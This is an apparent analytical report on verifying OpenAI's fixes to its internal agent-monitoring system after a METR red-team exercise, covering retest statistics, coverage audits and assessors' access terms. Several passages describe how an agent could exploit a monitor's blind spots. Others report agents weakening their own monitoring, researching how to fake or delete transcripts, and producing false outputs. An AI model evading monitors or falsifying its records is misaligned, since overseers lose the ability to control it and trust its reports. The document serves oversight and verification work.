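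To run this comparison, the tester needs the original test and a copy of the old system, kept apart from live work. OpenAI might find it hard to provide that copy because the monitor has changed since the exercise. It could instead copy the current system and remove only the patch. This comparison would be better in one respect, because the two versions would differ only in the patch. If OpenAI could do neither, the tester would have to rely on the researchers' notes from the summer and should state that the result is less certain.

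The tester then examines the change itself to check that it fixes the cause of the flaw and not just the symptom. This requires the code or settings from before and after the change, and the engineers' explanation of the cause. In the invented example, the engineers might have added the missing tool to a list of tools that the monitor covers. That would fix the reported problem, but the next tool someone builds could also be missing from the list. Making the monitor cover every tool by default would prevent this. Both patches would pass the original test, but the tester could tell them apart by reading the code.

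The tester needs to confirm that every copy of the live system is running the patched version. The live machines can report a version number or a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash of the live file matches that of the file the tester examined, the two files are almost certainly identical. This is better evidence than an engineer's record of approving the change, which is not enough because a company can approve a change days before it reaches all its servers. For a monitor built on an AI model, the tester also has to check which model is running, along with its prompt and settings, because changing any of these can alter what the monitor catches.

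### The retest and its result

The tester then repeats the original test on the repaired system under the same conditions. A passing result should include evidence that the system did the right thing. In the invented example, the tester would look for the tool's records arriving at the monitor. An error message would not be enough, because the test might have stopped before it reached the patched part. The tester should keep logs of both what the agent did and what the monitor received.

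Repeating the original test rules out a patch that does nothing, but developers often block the reported method and miss similar ones. So the tester needs to try variants, and should base them on the cause of the flaw rather than the report's wording. In the example, that would mean checking other tools that send their records the same way. The engineers who wrote the patch should not see the new cases beforehand, or they might fix only those. The evidence is a list of what the tester tried, with the results and the time spent.

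Penetration testers often chain several vulnerabilities together to compromise one part of a system, according to the guidance that WithPCI reproduces. Fixing any one of them breaks the chain, so the original attack would fail even if the other vulnerabilities remained and could be used in a different chain. The tester should therefore check each vulnerability separately.

The tester also has to check that the patch has not broken anything else. This requires running the company's existing tests before and after the change, and checking a sample of ordinary work. False alarms matter as much as crashes. A monitor that flagged every action would pass any retest of its ability to catch bad ones, but it would be useless because people could not examine all the alerts. Victoria Pillitteri, who led NIST's 2025 update of its catalog, said the revised controls emphasize monitoring the component being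 updated and its relationship to the whole system.

NIST points out that releasing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to use the flaw, but raises the risk that a less thoroughly tested patch will disrupt operations. A company may therefore be right to release a quick repair and improve it later. The tester would then need to test the final version too, since the result for the quick repair may not apply to it.

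At the end, the tester records each finding as closed, partly closed or open:

- Closed means that the original test and the variants no longer work, the repaired version is running everywhere it should be, and the tester found no serious new fault.
- Partly closed means that the patch blocks the original method but a variant still works, or that the patch has reached only some of the systems that need it.
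- Open means that the original test still works.

A finding that nobody has retested does not belong in any of these groups. The PCI questionnaire usefully separates "Not Tested" from "Not in Place". "Not tested" also accurately describes what METR reported about OpenAI's patches. The record should also include the date and version, because a later change could undo the repair.

If a patch fails, the company should find out why before it tries again. In August 2025, NIST added a control for this called Root Cause Analysis, under which an organization reviews what went wrong with an update, draws up a plan and carries it out.

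### Why a monitor built on an AI model is harder to retest

Ordinary code usually gives the same output for the same input, so a few tests and a reading of the code can show whether many of the reported weaknesses have been fixed. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, two of the weaknesses METR reported were settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. A tester can check whether either setting can still do that.

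The AI model that reviews agents' actions may flag a record on one run and pass the same record on the next, and a small difference in wording can change the result. If a monitor misses a certain behavior 30% of the time, a single retest still has a 70% chance of succeeding.

The remedy is to run many trials and calculate what they rule out. Suppose the monitor misses a proportion *q* of cases, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it catches every case in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this probability to 5% and solve for *q*:

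*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper 95% bound. It is close to 3/*n* unless the number of trials, *n*, is small, and statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Number of trials, with no misses | Upper 95% bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 60 trials without a miss, the tester can say that the miss rate is probably below 4.9%, because a higher rate would produce 60 straight successes less than 5% of the time. By the same standard, a single successful trial shows only that the miss rate is probably below 95%.

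If the monitor misses even one of the 60 cases, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 7.7%. The tester must choose the number of trials in advance and report every miss, because someone who restarted the count after each miss would eventually get 60 successes in a row, even from a poor monitor.

The comparison with the old monitor also matters more here. If the old monitor missed 40% of cases and the new one misses none in 60, the patch has clearly helped. But if the old monitor missed only 2%, it would have a 30% chance of catching all 60 cases itself, so the tester would need more trials to show that the patch helped.

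Running the monitor 300 times on a single record shows how reliably it judges that record. To learn how well it handles a type of behavior, the tester needs many different records of that behavior. Writing 300 realistic, distinct records takes much more work than running the monitor on them.

### When an agent chooses the case

The formula assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the monitor will meet later. This is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent misunderstanding an instruction and deleting the wrong file. The assumption fails when an agent is trying to avoid detection, because the agent would choose the cases the monitor handles worst.

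Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of harmful action, and the monitor always catches 999 of them and always misses the other. A tester who picked 300 cases at random would have a 74% chance of seeing no misses. The tester would then report that the miss rate was probably below 1%, which is correct because the true rate is 0.1%. But an agent that knew about the missed type could use it to escape detection every time.

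More random trials would not solve this. With 3,000 trials the tester would probably find the missed type, but a real monitor has to handle far more than 1,000 possible types of action, and nobody can list them all.

The agent has to find the monitor's weak spot, and a failed attempt could trigger an alert. That gives some protection against an agent that learns by trial and error, but much less against one that already has information about what the monitor misses.

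A tester can search for failures as an adversary would, using everything known about how the monitor works, instead of sampling at random. The tester then reports the effort made and what it found, for example that two skilled people with full access spent ten days looking for a way past the patch and did not find one. This does not give a miss rate, and its value depends on the skill of the people searching. Still, it is more relevant than random sampling to METR's standard, which concerns deliberate attacks. A thorough retest would use both methods, since the monitor also has to catch ordinary mistakes.

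### OpenAI's work with government testers in 2025

OpenAI has worked with outside testers on repairs before. Its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects from that year, one with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and one with the UK's AI Security Institute.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and found two new vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the vulnerabilities immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

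OpenAI responded quickly to a serious problem, but it does not say whether CAISI repeated its attack on the repaired product. NIST later credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to the companies' own posts for a description of them. The public evidence that the fixes worked therefore comes from OpenAI.

A single failed attempt to repeat CAISI's attack would not have confirmed the fix either. The attack worked only about half the time, so it could easily have failed once even if OpenAI had changed nothing. Five failures in a row would have been much better evidence, since the chance of that would be only about 3% if the attack still worked half the time. The attack also combined conventional software flaws with a weakness in how the AI agent behaved, so OpenAI could have stopped it by fixing only some of these problems. A tester would have needed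 to check the software flaws separately by reading the code.

The case also shows why severity is hard to judge. CAISI at first thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to attackers because other protections in the product would block an attack. It found a way around those protections only after further analysis. A company that had ranked its findings by the first assessment might have left both vulnerabilities unrepaired.

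The UK institute's project came much closer to independent verification. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against using its models for biological harm. Its testers would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and the testers would try again. The two teams met about once a week.

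The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training its classifiers (models that sort content into categories). It also tested its monitoring on a set of attacks the institute had found. This kind of test shows whether known attacks still work, but a company can tune a monitor to catch those attacks without making it much better at catching new ones. Further probing by the institute's testers was a better check because they could change their methods after each repair.

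By OpenAI's account, the AI Security Institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Toward the end of testing, finding an attack that worked across the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who tried to develop one. This evidence from an adversarial search suggests that the repairs made a difference as a group. It does not show that the testers confirmed each repair, because OpenAI did not publish results for individual findings. The institute publicly welcomed the post, so OpenAI probably did not misrepresent the institute's view.

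OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, built special configurations for them and switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. It also let them read its monitoring models' written reasoning, which can show why a monitor missed something. A tester checking the 2026 patches would benefit from the same access.

The project concerned people misusing OpenAI's products, while METR and Redwood studied how agents are monitored inside the company. But both involved sensitive safeguards that were changing during the tests. In 2025, OpenAI managed repeated outside testing while preparing two major releases.

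## How to check the monitor's coverage and that repairs last

All of OpenAI's patches could pass a retest while the monitor still missed much of what the company's agents do. A retest checks for a known flaw, so it cannot reveal a tool that nobody connected to the monitor. To find such gaps, a tester has to start with everything the agents did and work out how much of it the monitor reviewed.

### Activity, eligible traffic and reviews

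Even eligible traffic does not always get a review. Bot Mutiny mentions errors, bugs and load shedding, in which an overloaded system drops some of its work.

In an invented example, agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 900,000 are eligible for monitoring, and the monitor reviews 855,000. The company could truthfully say that 90% of actions were eligible or that the monitor reviewed 95% of eligible actions. But someone worried about what an agent might do unobserved most needs to know the share of all actions that the monitor reviewed, which is 85.5%.

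METR's estimate of 75% to 94% is the share of traffic eligible for monitoring. It covers agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 on the Responses API, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. The Reuters story in Claims Journal leaves out the API, so the estimate seems to cover all internal agent traffic from those models. METR also reported "substantial uncertainty in both directions", so the true share could lie outside the range.

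Internal Codex agents produced part of that traffic. Since 99.2% of their traffic was eligible, most of the ineligible traffic must have come from other agents. The actual split isn't public, but if Codex agents had produced half of the total, only about 51% to 89% of the rest would have been eligible.

Roughly 10% of eligible Codex traffic went unreviewed between May and July, so the monitor reviewed very roughly 89% of Codex traffic on this interface (99.2% × 90%).

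According to OpenAI's figures, the monitor returned errors on fewer than 0.2% of requests. METR found that the monitor received the full record of what an agent saw, with minor exceptions. So when a session did reach the monitor, the monitor usually had the information it needed to judge it.

None of these estimates covers agents on OpenAI's internal research service, and nobody has published an estimate of what share of all agent activity at OpenAI the monitor reviewed.

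### The figure from March 2026

The traffic that OpenAI put outside the monitor's coverage in March, less than 0.1%, came mainly from bespoke or local setups, according to IT Brief UK, and OpenAI was working to close the gap. METR's estimates have different denominators and cover later periods:

| Estimate | Share of what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% outside coverage (OpenAI) | Internal coding agents' traffic | March 2026 |
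| 0.8% not eligible (METR) | Internal Codex traffic on the Responses API | On or before July 21 |
| About 10% unreviewed (METR) | Eligible internal Codex traffic | May to July |
| 6% to 25% not eligible (METR) | Agent traffic on the Responses API from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | On or before July 21 |

"Outside coverage" most naturally means traffic that OpenAI had not connected to the monitor, especially as OpenAI said the main source was unusual setups. On that reading, the closest match among METR's figures is the 0.8% that was not eligible. That is at least eight times the March figure, but the traffic had changed a lot in the meantime. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. New ways of using agents could have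 appeared between March and July without anyone connecting them to the monitor.

The March figure measured how much traffic OpenAI had connected to the monitor, not how much the monitor reviewed, so it is less reassuring than it sounded. The 10% gap was in traffic that OpenAI intended to monitor, and the March figure could have been accurate even if that gap already existed. The public record does not show whether it did. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted sessions, requests or words of text, which can change the percentage a great deal.

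### Checking a random sample

*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR recommends companies carefully track all inference, meaning every time a model runs, and compare it with the monitor's logs. An outside tester could use the same comparison to audit the monitor's coverage.

The tester needs a list of agent sessions from a source independent of the monitoring system, because the monitor's own log would omit any session that never reached the monitor. Billing records or logs from the servers that run the models would be better sources, since a fault in the monitor should not remove anything from them.

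The tester decides which period to study and what counts as a review, then draws 1,000 sessions at random from the list. The company should not choose these sessions or know them in advance. For each session, the tester looks for a matching review in the monitor's log and checks that the review covers the whole session.

Suppose the tester finds a match for 988 sessions and none for the other 12. The estimated share of sessions without a review is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different answer, so the tester should also report a 95% interval. One standard method finds the lowest and highest true rates, *p*, that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *X* is the number of unmatched sessions in a sample of 1,000, then:

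- P(*X* ≥ 12) = 2.5% when *p* is about 0.6%
- P(*X* ≤ 12) = 2.5% when *p* is about 2.1%

The interval is therefore roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. It would be almost the same whether OpenAI's agents had run a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million, so the audit doesn't need a much larger sample as agent use grows.

This result would be enough to reject a claim that less than 0.1% of sessions went unreviewed. If that claim were true, the chance of finding 12 or more unreviewed sessions in the sample would be less than one in a billion. To support the claim, the tester would need to check about 3,000 sessions and find none unreviewed, according to the rule of three.

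Large gaps are much easier to find. If 10% of sessions had no review, a random sample of 50 sessions would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one. METR's 10% was a share of traffic, not sessions, so the numbers for the real gap would differ, but a small monthly audit would probably have exposed it early.

The tester then has to find out why the 12 sessions have no match. Perhaps 5 came from a tool that OpenAI never meant to monitor, and the other 7 were eligible for review but didn't get one. Then 99.5% of the sampled sessions were eligible, and 7 of those 995 (0.7%) went unreviewed. OpenAI would need to decide whether to extend the monitor to the tool, and to fix whatever caused the 7 misses. METR also suggests requiring explicit approval for any unmonitored request. With that rule, the tester could check whether someone had approved leaving out the 5 sessions.

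OpenAI should have a computer compare the two complete lists every day, if it can. An outsider would still want a sample to check that the company's comparison works. Someone also has to open individual records, because a matching session number does not prove that the monitor reviewed everything in the session.

Counting only sessions can hide a serious gap in coverage if some sessions are much longer than others. For example, if a monitor covered 990 sessions of 100 actions each but missed 10 sessions of 10,000 actions each, it would have missed 1% of sessions but about half of all actions. The tester should therefore report the percentages of both sessions and actions missed.

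A simple random sample can also miss a rarely used tool. If a tool accounts for 0.05% of sessions, a sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of including no sessions with that tool. The tester can avoid this by sampling a minimum number of sessions for every tool and weighting the results by each tool's share of sessions.

### What missing records do to the estimate

Now suppose the tester draws 1,000 sessions and finds that 938 were reviewed, 12 were not, and the logs for the other 50 are missing. The unreviewed share of the sample is between 1.2%, if the monitor reviewed all 50, and 6.2%, if it reviewed none of them. After allowing for sampling error as well, the tester can say only that the true share across all sessions is probably between 0.6% and 7.9%.

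The tester should give the full range and say how many records were missing. Dropping the 50 sessions with missing logs and reporting 12 out of 950, or 1.3%, would assume that those sessions are otherwise like the rest. They may not be, because the fault that lost the logs could also have kept the sessions from reaching the monitor. A larger sample would not help much, since about 5% of its logs would probably be missing too.

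Sessions missing from the original list would be a bigger problem. If 20% of all agent activity ran on servers missing from the list, the sample would contain no information about that activity. Even if the tester knew that exactly 1.2% of the listed activity was unreviewed, the share for all activity could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%. The tester could look for missing servers by comparing the list with a separate record of how much computing power the company used. A large unexplained difference would suggest that the list was incomplete.

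METR had incomplete records during its separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident. After METR noted the limits of its data, OpenAI invited the investigators back in mid-August and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts, which METR thought greatly strengthened the report. The investigation also found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, so an audit should use records that agents have no permission to change.

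Although OpenAI can't collect the data it never logged on the Codex gap, it can decide now what to record so that an outsider could measure the next gap instead of roughly estimating its size.

### One day or several months

Even a perfect audit covers only the period its sessions come from. A sample drawn only from August 12, the day after the exercise ended, would have missed the Codex gap because OpenAI had already fixed it. The result would have been correct for that day, but readers could not have used it to judge the monitor's coverage in May, June or July.

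Accountants make a similar distinction in SOC 2 reports, which many technology companies commission to show customers how they protect data and keep systems running. In a Type 1 report, independent accountants assess whether the company's controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year, and list any failures they found.

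A report that OpenAI had patched a flaw by a certain date would be closest to Type 1, even if it included a successful retest. For evidence closer to Type 2, a tester could sample sessions throughout a period of, say, six months and retest the patched flaws several times during it. A SOC 2 report might not cover the agent monitor at all, since it covers only the systems and controls that the company and its accountants include.

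Regular sampling would usually find a large new gap sooner than a small one. The table assumes a tester checks 100 random sessions each week.

| Share of sessions the new gap affects | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at 100 sessions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Within the first week |
| 2% | 149 | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 3 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 weeks |

A small gap could therefore last more than half a year before this kind of audit found it. Comparing the complete lists every day would reveal it much sooner, so random sampling works better as a check on that comparison than as a replacement for it.

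The tester should also check when the misses happened. Suppose the 1,000 sampled sessions cover 90 days, or about 11 a day, and 11 of the 12 unmatched sessions come from the same day. The overall rate of 1.2% makes this look like a minor fault, but the monitor was probably off for that whole day, and an agent could have done a great deal in that time without review.

### When to check again

Coverage figures go out of date quickly because agent use at OpenAI is growing so fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. At that rate, use three months ago was about one-eighth of what it is now, so a coverage figure from then describes only a small part of current activity. Growth can also cause gaps directly, because a monitor that could handle the old load may start to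 leave some activity unchecked.

OpenAI has also changed the monitor. A week after the exercise ended, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work.

Some changes should prompt an immediate check, which need not repeat the whole audit. When the company introduces a new agent tool or moves agents to different servers, a tester should confirm that their records reach the monitor. A change to the reviewing model, its prompt or its settings calls for new tests of what the monitor catches. So does a more capable agent model, because it might find ways around the monitor that earlier models could not. If the company changes which traffic is eligible, it should publish the coverage percentage under both the old and new rules for at least one period. Otherwise,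 reported coverage could rise only because the company excluded the traffic that was hardest to monitor.

Later changes can also undo a patch. An engineer rewriting part of the monitor might delete a line without knowing that it fixed a flaw. The usual remedy is a regression test, which automatically repeats the original test whenever someone changes the code. If the flaw returns, the test fails and the engineers can stop the change before it goes live. OpenAI may already have such tests for METR's findings, but it has not said so publicly.

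These checks work only if someone knows about the change. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 report that its agents had weakened monitoring during routine coding work. If an agent can make such a change without telling anyone, OpenAI also needs to run checks at random times, from a system that its agents cannot edit.

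## What access and independence a verifier needs, and what OpenAI has agreed to

Outsiders can't retest OpenAI's patches or audit its monitor unless OpenAI gives them access. Readers would have little reason to trust the results if OpenAI controlled what outsiders could test and publish. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. At least two can describe the limits of their work more freely than OpenAI's earlier terms allowed. But only one of the planned assessments would test the monitor again, and OpenAI's agreement to it was preliminary.

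### What a verifier would need

A verifier would need the full list of findings, including those OpenAI decided did not affect its production safeguards. Otherwise it could check the repairs but not OpenAI's decision about what needed repairing. METR's leaders have only a redacted version of the summer report, so METR might need OpenAI's permission before anyone except the two original researchers could work from the full text.

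The verifier would also have to read the changed code and the live system's settings. OpenAI gave the two researchers similar access in July, so it already has a way to provide it on its own premises.

A verifier needs explicit permission to test, because someone trying to get past a live monitor looks like an attacker and OpenAI's security staff would rightly stop them. OpenAI seems to accept this. According to Constantin, OpenAI's September guidance asks for authorized testing under realistic conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls. The permission should also cover test variants the verifier thinks of later, because if OpenAI had to approve each test in advance, its engineers could prepare for it.

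OpenAI can reasonably decide when and where tests run, since a careless test could disrupt the live system, but the verifier should decide what to try and how long to spend on each finding. If OpenAI chose which findings to retest, the verifier should disclose that, because a company could offer only the repairs it was most confident about.

Money can also affect a verifier's judgment. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. An assessor that got much of its income from OpenAI might still worry about losing the next contract. METR took no payment for its August investigation and says this is its standard policy. But only OpenAI can provide access, so even an assessor that refuses payment depends on it. An agreement that guaranteed several visits,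 whatever the first one found, would reduce the pressure to please OpenAI.

Finally, the verifier needs the right to publish a verdict on each finding and to say what OpenAI withheld. The verdicts need not include technical details. If a patch failed, the verifier could wait for a second repair before publishing, to avoid telling attackers that a weakness remains.

### How access limits the verdict

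*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels range from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

The same reasoning applies to patches. The table below is specific to patches, and its rows do not match the paper's levels one for one. Each row adds to the access in the row above.

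| What the verifier has | The most the verifier could conclude |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's public statement | OpenAI says it made changes |
| The full findings and interviews with engineers | OpenAI's account of each repair is plausible |
| The changed code and settings | Each change appears to fix the cause of the flaw |
| Permission to test the live system | The original test and the variants tried no longer succeed on this version |
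| Repeat visits and independent logs | The repairs lasted through the period checked |

The two researchers could read the code in the summer, but they used that access to find flaws, not to check repairs. The public still has the level of access described in the first row.

A verifier who relies on files and logs from OpenAI also has to assume they are genuine. OpenAI probably wouldn't falsify them, but its agents might. In METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, agents had deliberately produced false outputs in more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. METR says these were easy to notice and looked like tests, but they show that even an honest company can hand over inaccurate records.

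Some researchers doubt that auditing AI companies is practical yet. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't usually make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving personal views.

This objection is strong against auditing a broad claim that a model is safe, but much weaker against auditing patches, because testers routinely check whether a known attack still works. It would be strong again if OpenAI claimed its repaired monitor could withstand any agent determined to evade it.

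### OpenAI's earlier terms for outside assessors

In November 2025, OpenAI said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check their accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it published with that statement, both the assessor's work and the terms of the agreement were confidential, so an assessor generally needed OpenAI's consent to publish a finding or describe the contract.

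A developer's right to approve a report doesn't always keep unfavorable findings out of it. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary (METR, 2026). The summary still reported that METR had detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for other changes.

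METR had better terms when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

Anthropic's terms let METR disagree with the company in public and tell readers about any important gaps in the evidence. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR could not describe what OpenAI had removed if OpenAI objected. Terms like Anthropic's would be enough for a useful public verdict on OpenAI's patches.

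Anthropic has also gone further on access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would have employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews.

### What the August investigation left out

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published in August, did not assess OpenAI's repairs either. The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR says the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and "planned remediation steps" was out of scope.

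The investigators did not see OpenAI's own incident report before OpenAI published it, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Almost all their data came from July 7 to 13. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after July 13.

METR's assurance about redactions in that report covered only the questions METR had agreed to study, so it is not evidence that any repair worked.

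### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and Transluce, a nonprofit lab, investigates how models behave.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. The assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible, depending on what an assessment needs.

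| Assessment | What it examines | Could it help verify the patches? |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this | Indirectly |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unlikely |
| METR, alignment | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Indirectly, and mainly for training |
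| METR, monitor (preliminary) | The monitoring of OpenAI's agents | Yes, if it includes the summer findings |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Unlikely |

In its alignment assessment, METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It will have the monitoring records for the training run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The monitor did not cover any reinforcement learning runs when the summer exercise began, so the assessment could show how well OpenAI now monitors training. It would show much less about how well OpenAI has fixed its monitoring of the agents that staff use for everyday coding.

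Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. One of the claims it will examine is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The monitor's records are an obvious source of evidence, but they might not include such attempts if one of the patches failed. Apollo would therefore benefit from knowing whether the patches work, even though checking them is not part of its assignment.

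Apollo will also assess whether the reasoning behind a subversion attempt would be detectable, but the monitor can't flag even obviously suspicious reasoning if it never receives it.

### The second monitor assessment

The most relevant plan is for METR to assess the monitor a second time. OpenAI said it had "preliminarily agreed" to this and linked to a proposal METR published on October 14, eight days before METR's post reporting the patch claim.

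It is unclear whether the second assessment will include the patches. METR could study the expanded monitor without returning to the summer findings. That would be worthwhile, especially since the monitor has changed so much, but it would leave OpenAI's claim unchecked. Including the summer findings should take little extra work, because a METR employee helped discover them and OpenAI has the full report.

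A published result by early December 2026 would have been surprisingly fast. Even if the second assessment had begun on the day of the announcement and followed the summer exercise's schedule, it would be published in mid-February 2027. Of the other assessments, Transluce's six weeks start in early December, and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March at the earliest.

### Redactions and unreleased models

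The new agreements are clearly better on redaction than the summer terms. Apollo says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to publicly discuss conditions and limits an essential part of the pilot.

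Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar rights. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, and can disclose whether those redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A verifier of the patches would need the same right to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. If OpenAI refused to show the code for two repairs, for example, readers could then see that the verdict did not cover those repairs.

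Transluce also accepted a more serious restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This may do little harm to a study of OpenAI's alignment tests, since Transluce can publish results on released models. But it could keep the most important findings of a study of internal monitoring from being published. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, and METR's evidence suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

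### Talking to employees

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a patch has not reached a group of servers. If the assessor had access to those servers, they could check the version numbers and publish the results. Without access, they would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not that a patch was missing.

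This rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong or may know only part of the story. But an attestation, like the patch claim, is still OpenAI's statement about its own systems, so the rule works best when the assessor has enough access to check what employees say.

OpenAI also limits which employees Apollo can speak to freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a failed patch privately.

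### Conflicts, disputes and time for repairs

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible when outsiders will see unreleased models. But a company could use screening to keep out its toughest critics, so assessors should disclose how many people the company rejected.

OpenAI's announcement included rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Among the assessors, conflicts seem most relevant to Goodfire. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would be a less convincing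 judge of the patches than METR.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

This process would be valuable for the patches because a committee with the full findings could notice if OpenAI had left a serious flaw out of its claim. But the process is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the public might never learn what the committee decided. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. If a patch fails, then, somebody must have the authority to order another repair, and that repair must have a deadline.

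OpenAI's September guidance gives companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. The assessor could use that time to test the fixes, then publish the problems and the test results together. The period should have a set end date, or a company could postpone publication by delaying its fixes.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after a similar promise from Anthropic. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the November program fell far short of Altman's promise.

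One of them, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

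On September 29, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators needed access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted less access than that, although it called the project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations. That was probably reasonable, since refusing would have left it with no inside access.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and help establish best practices. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees the company has not approved in advance, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing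 key safety claims.

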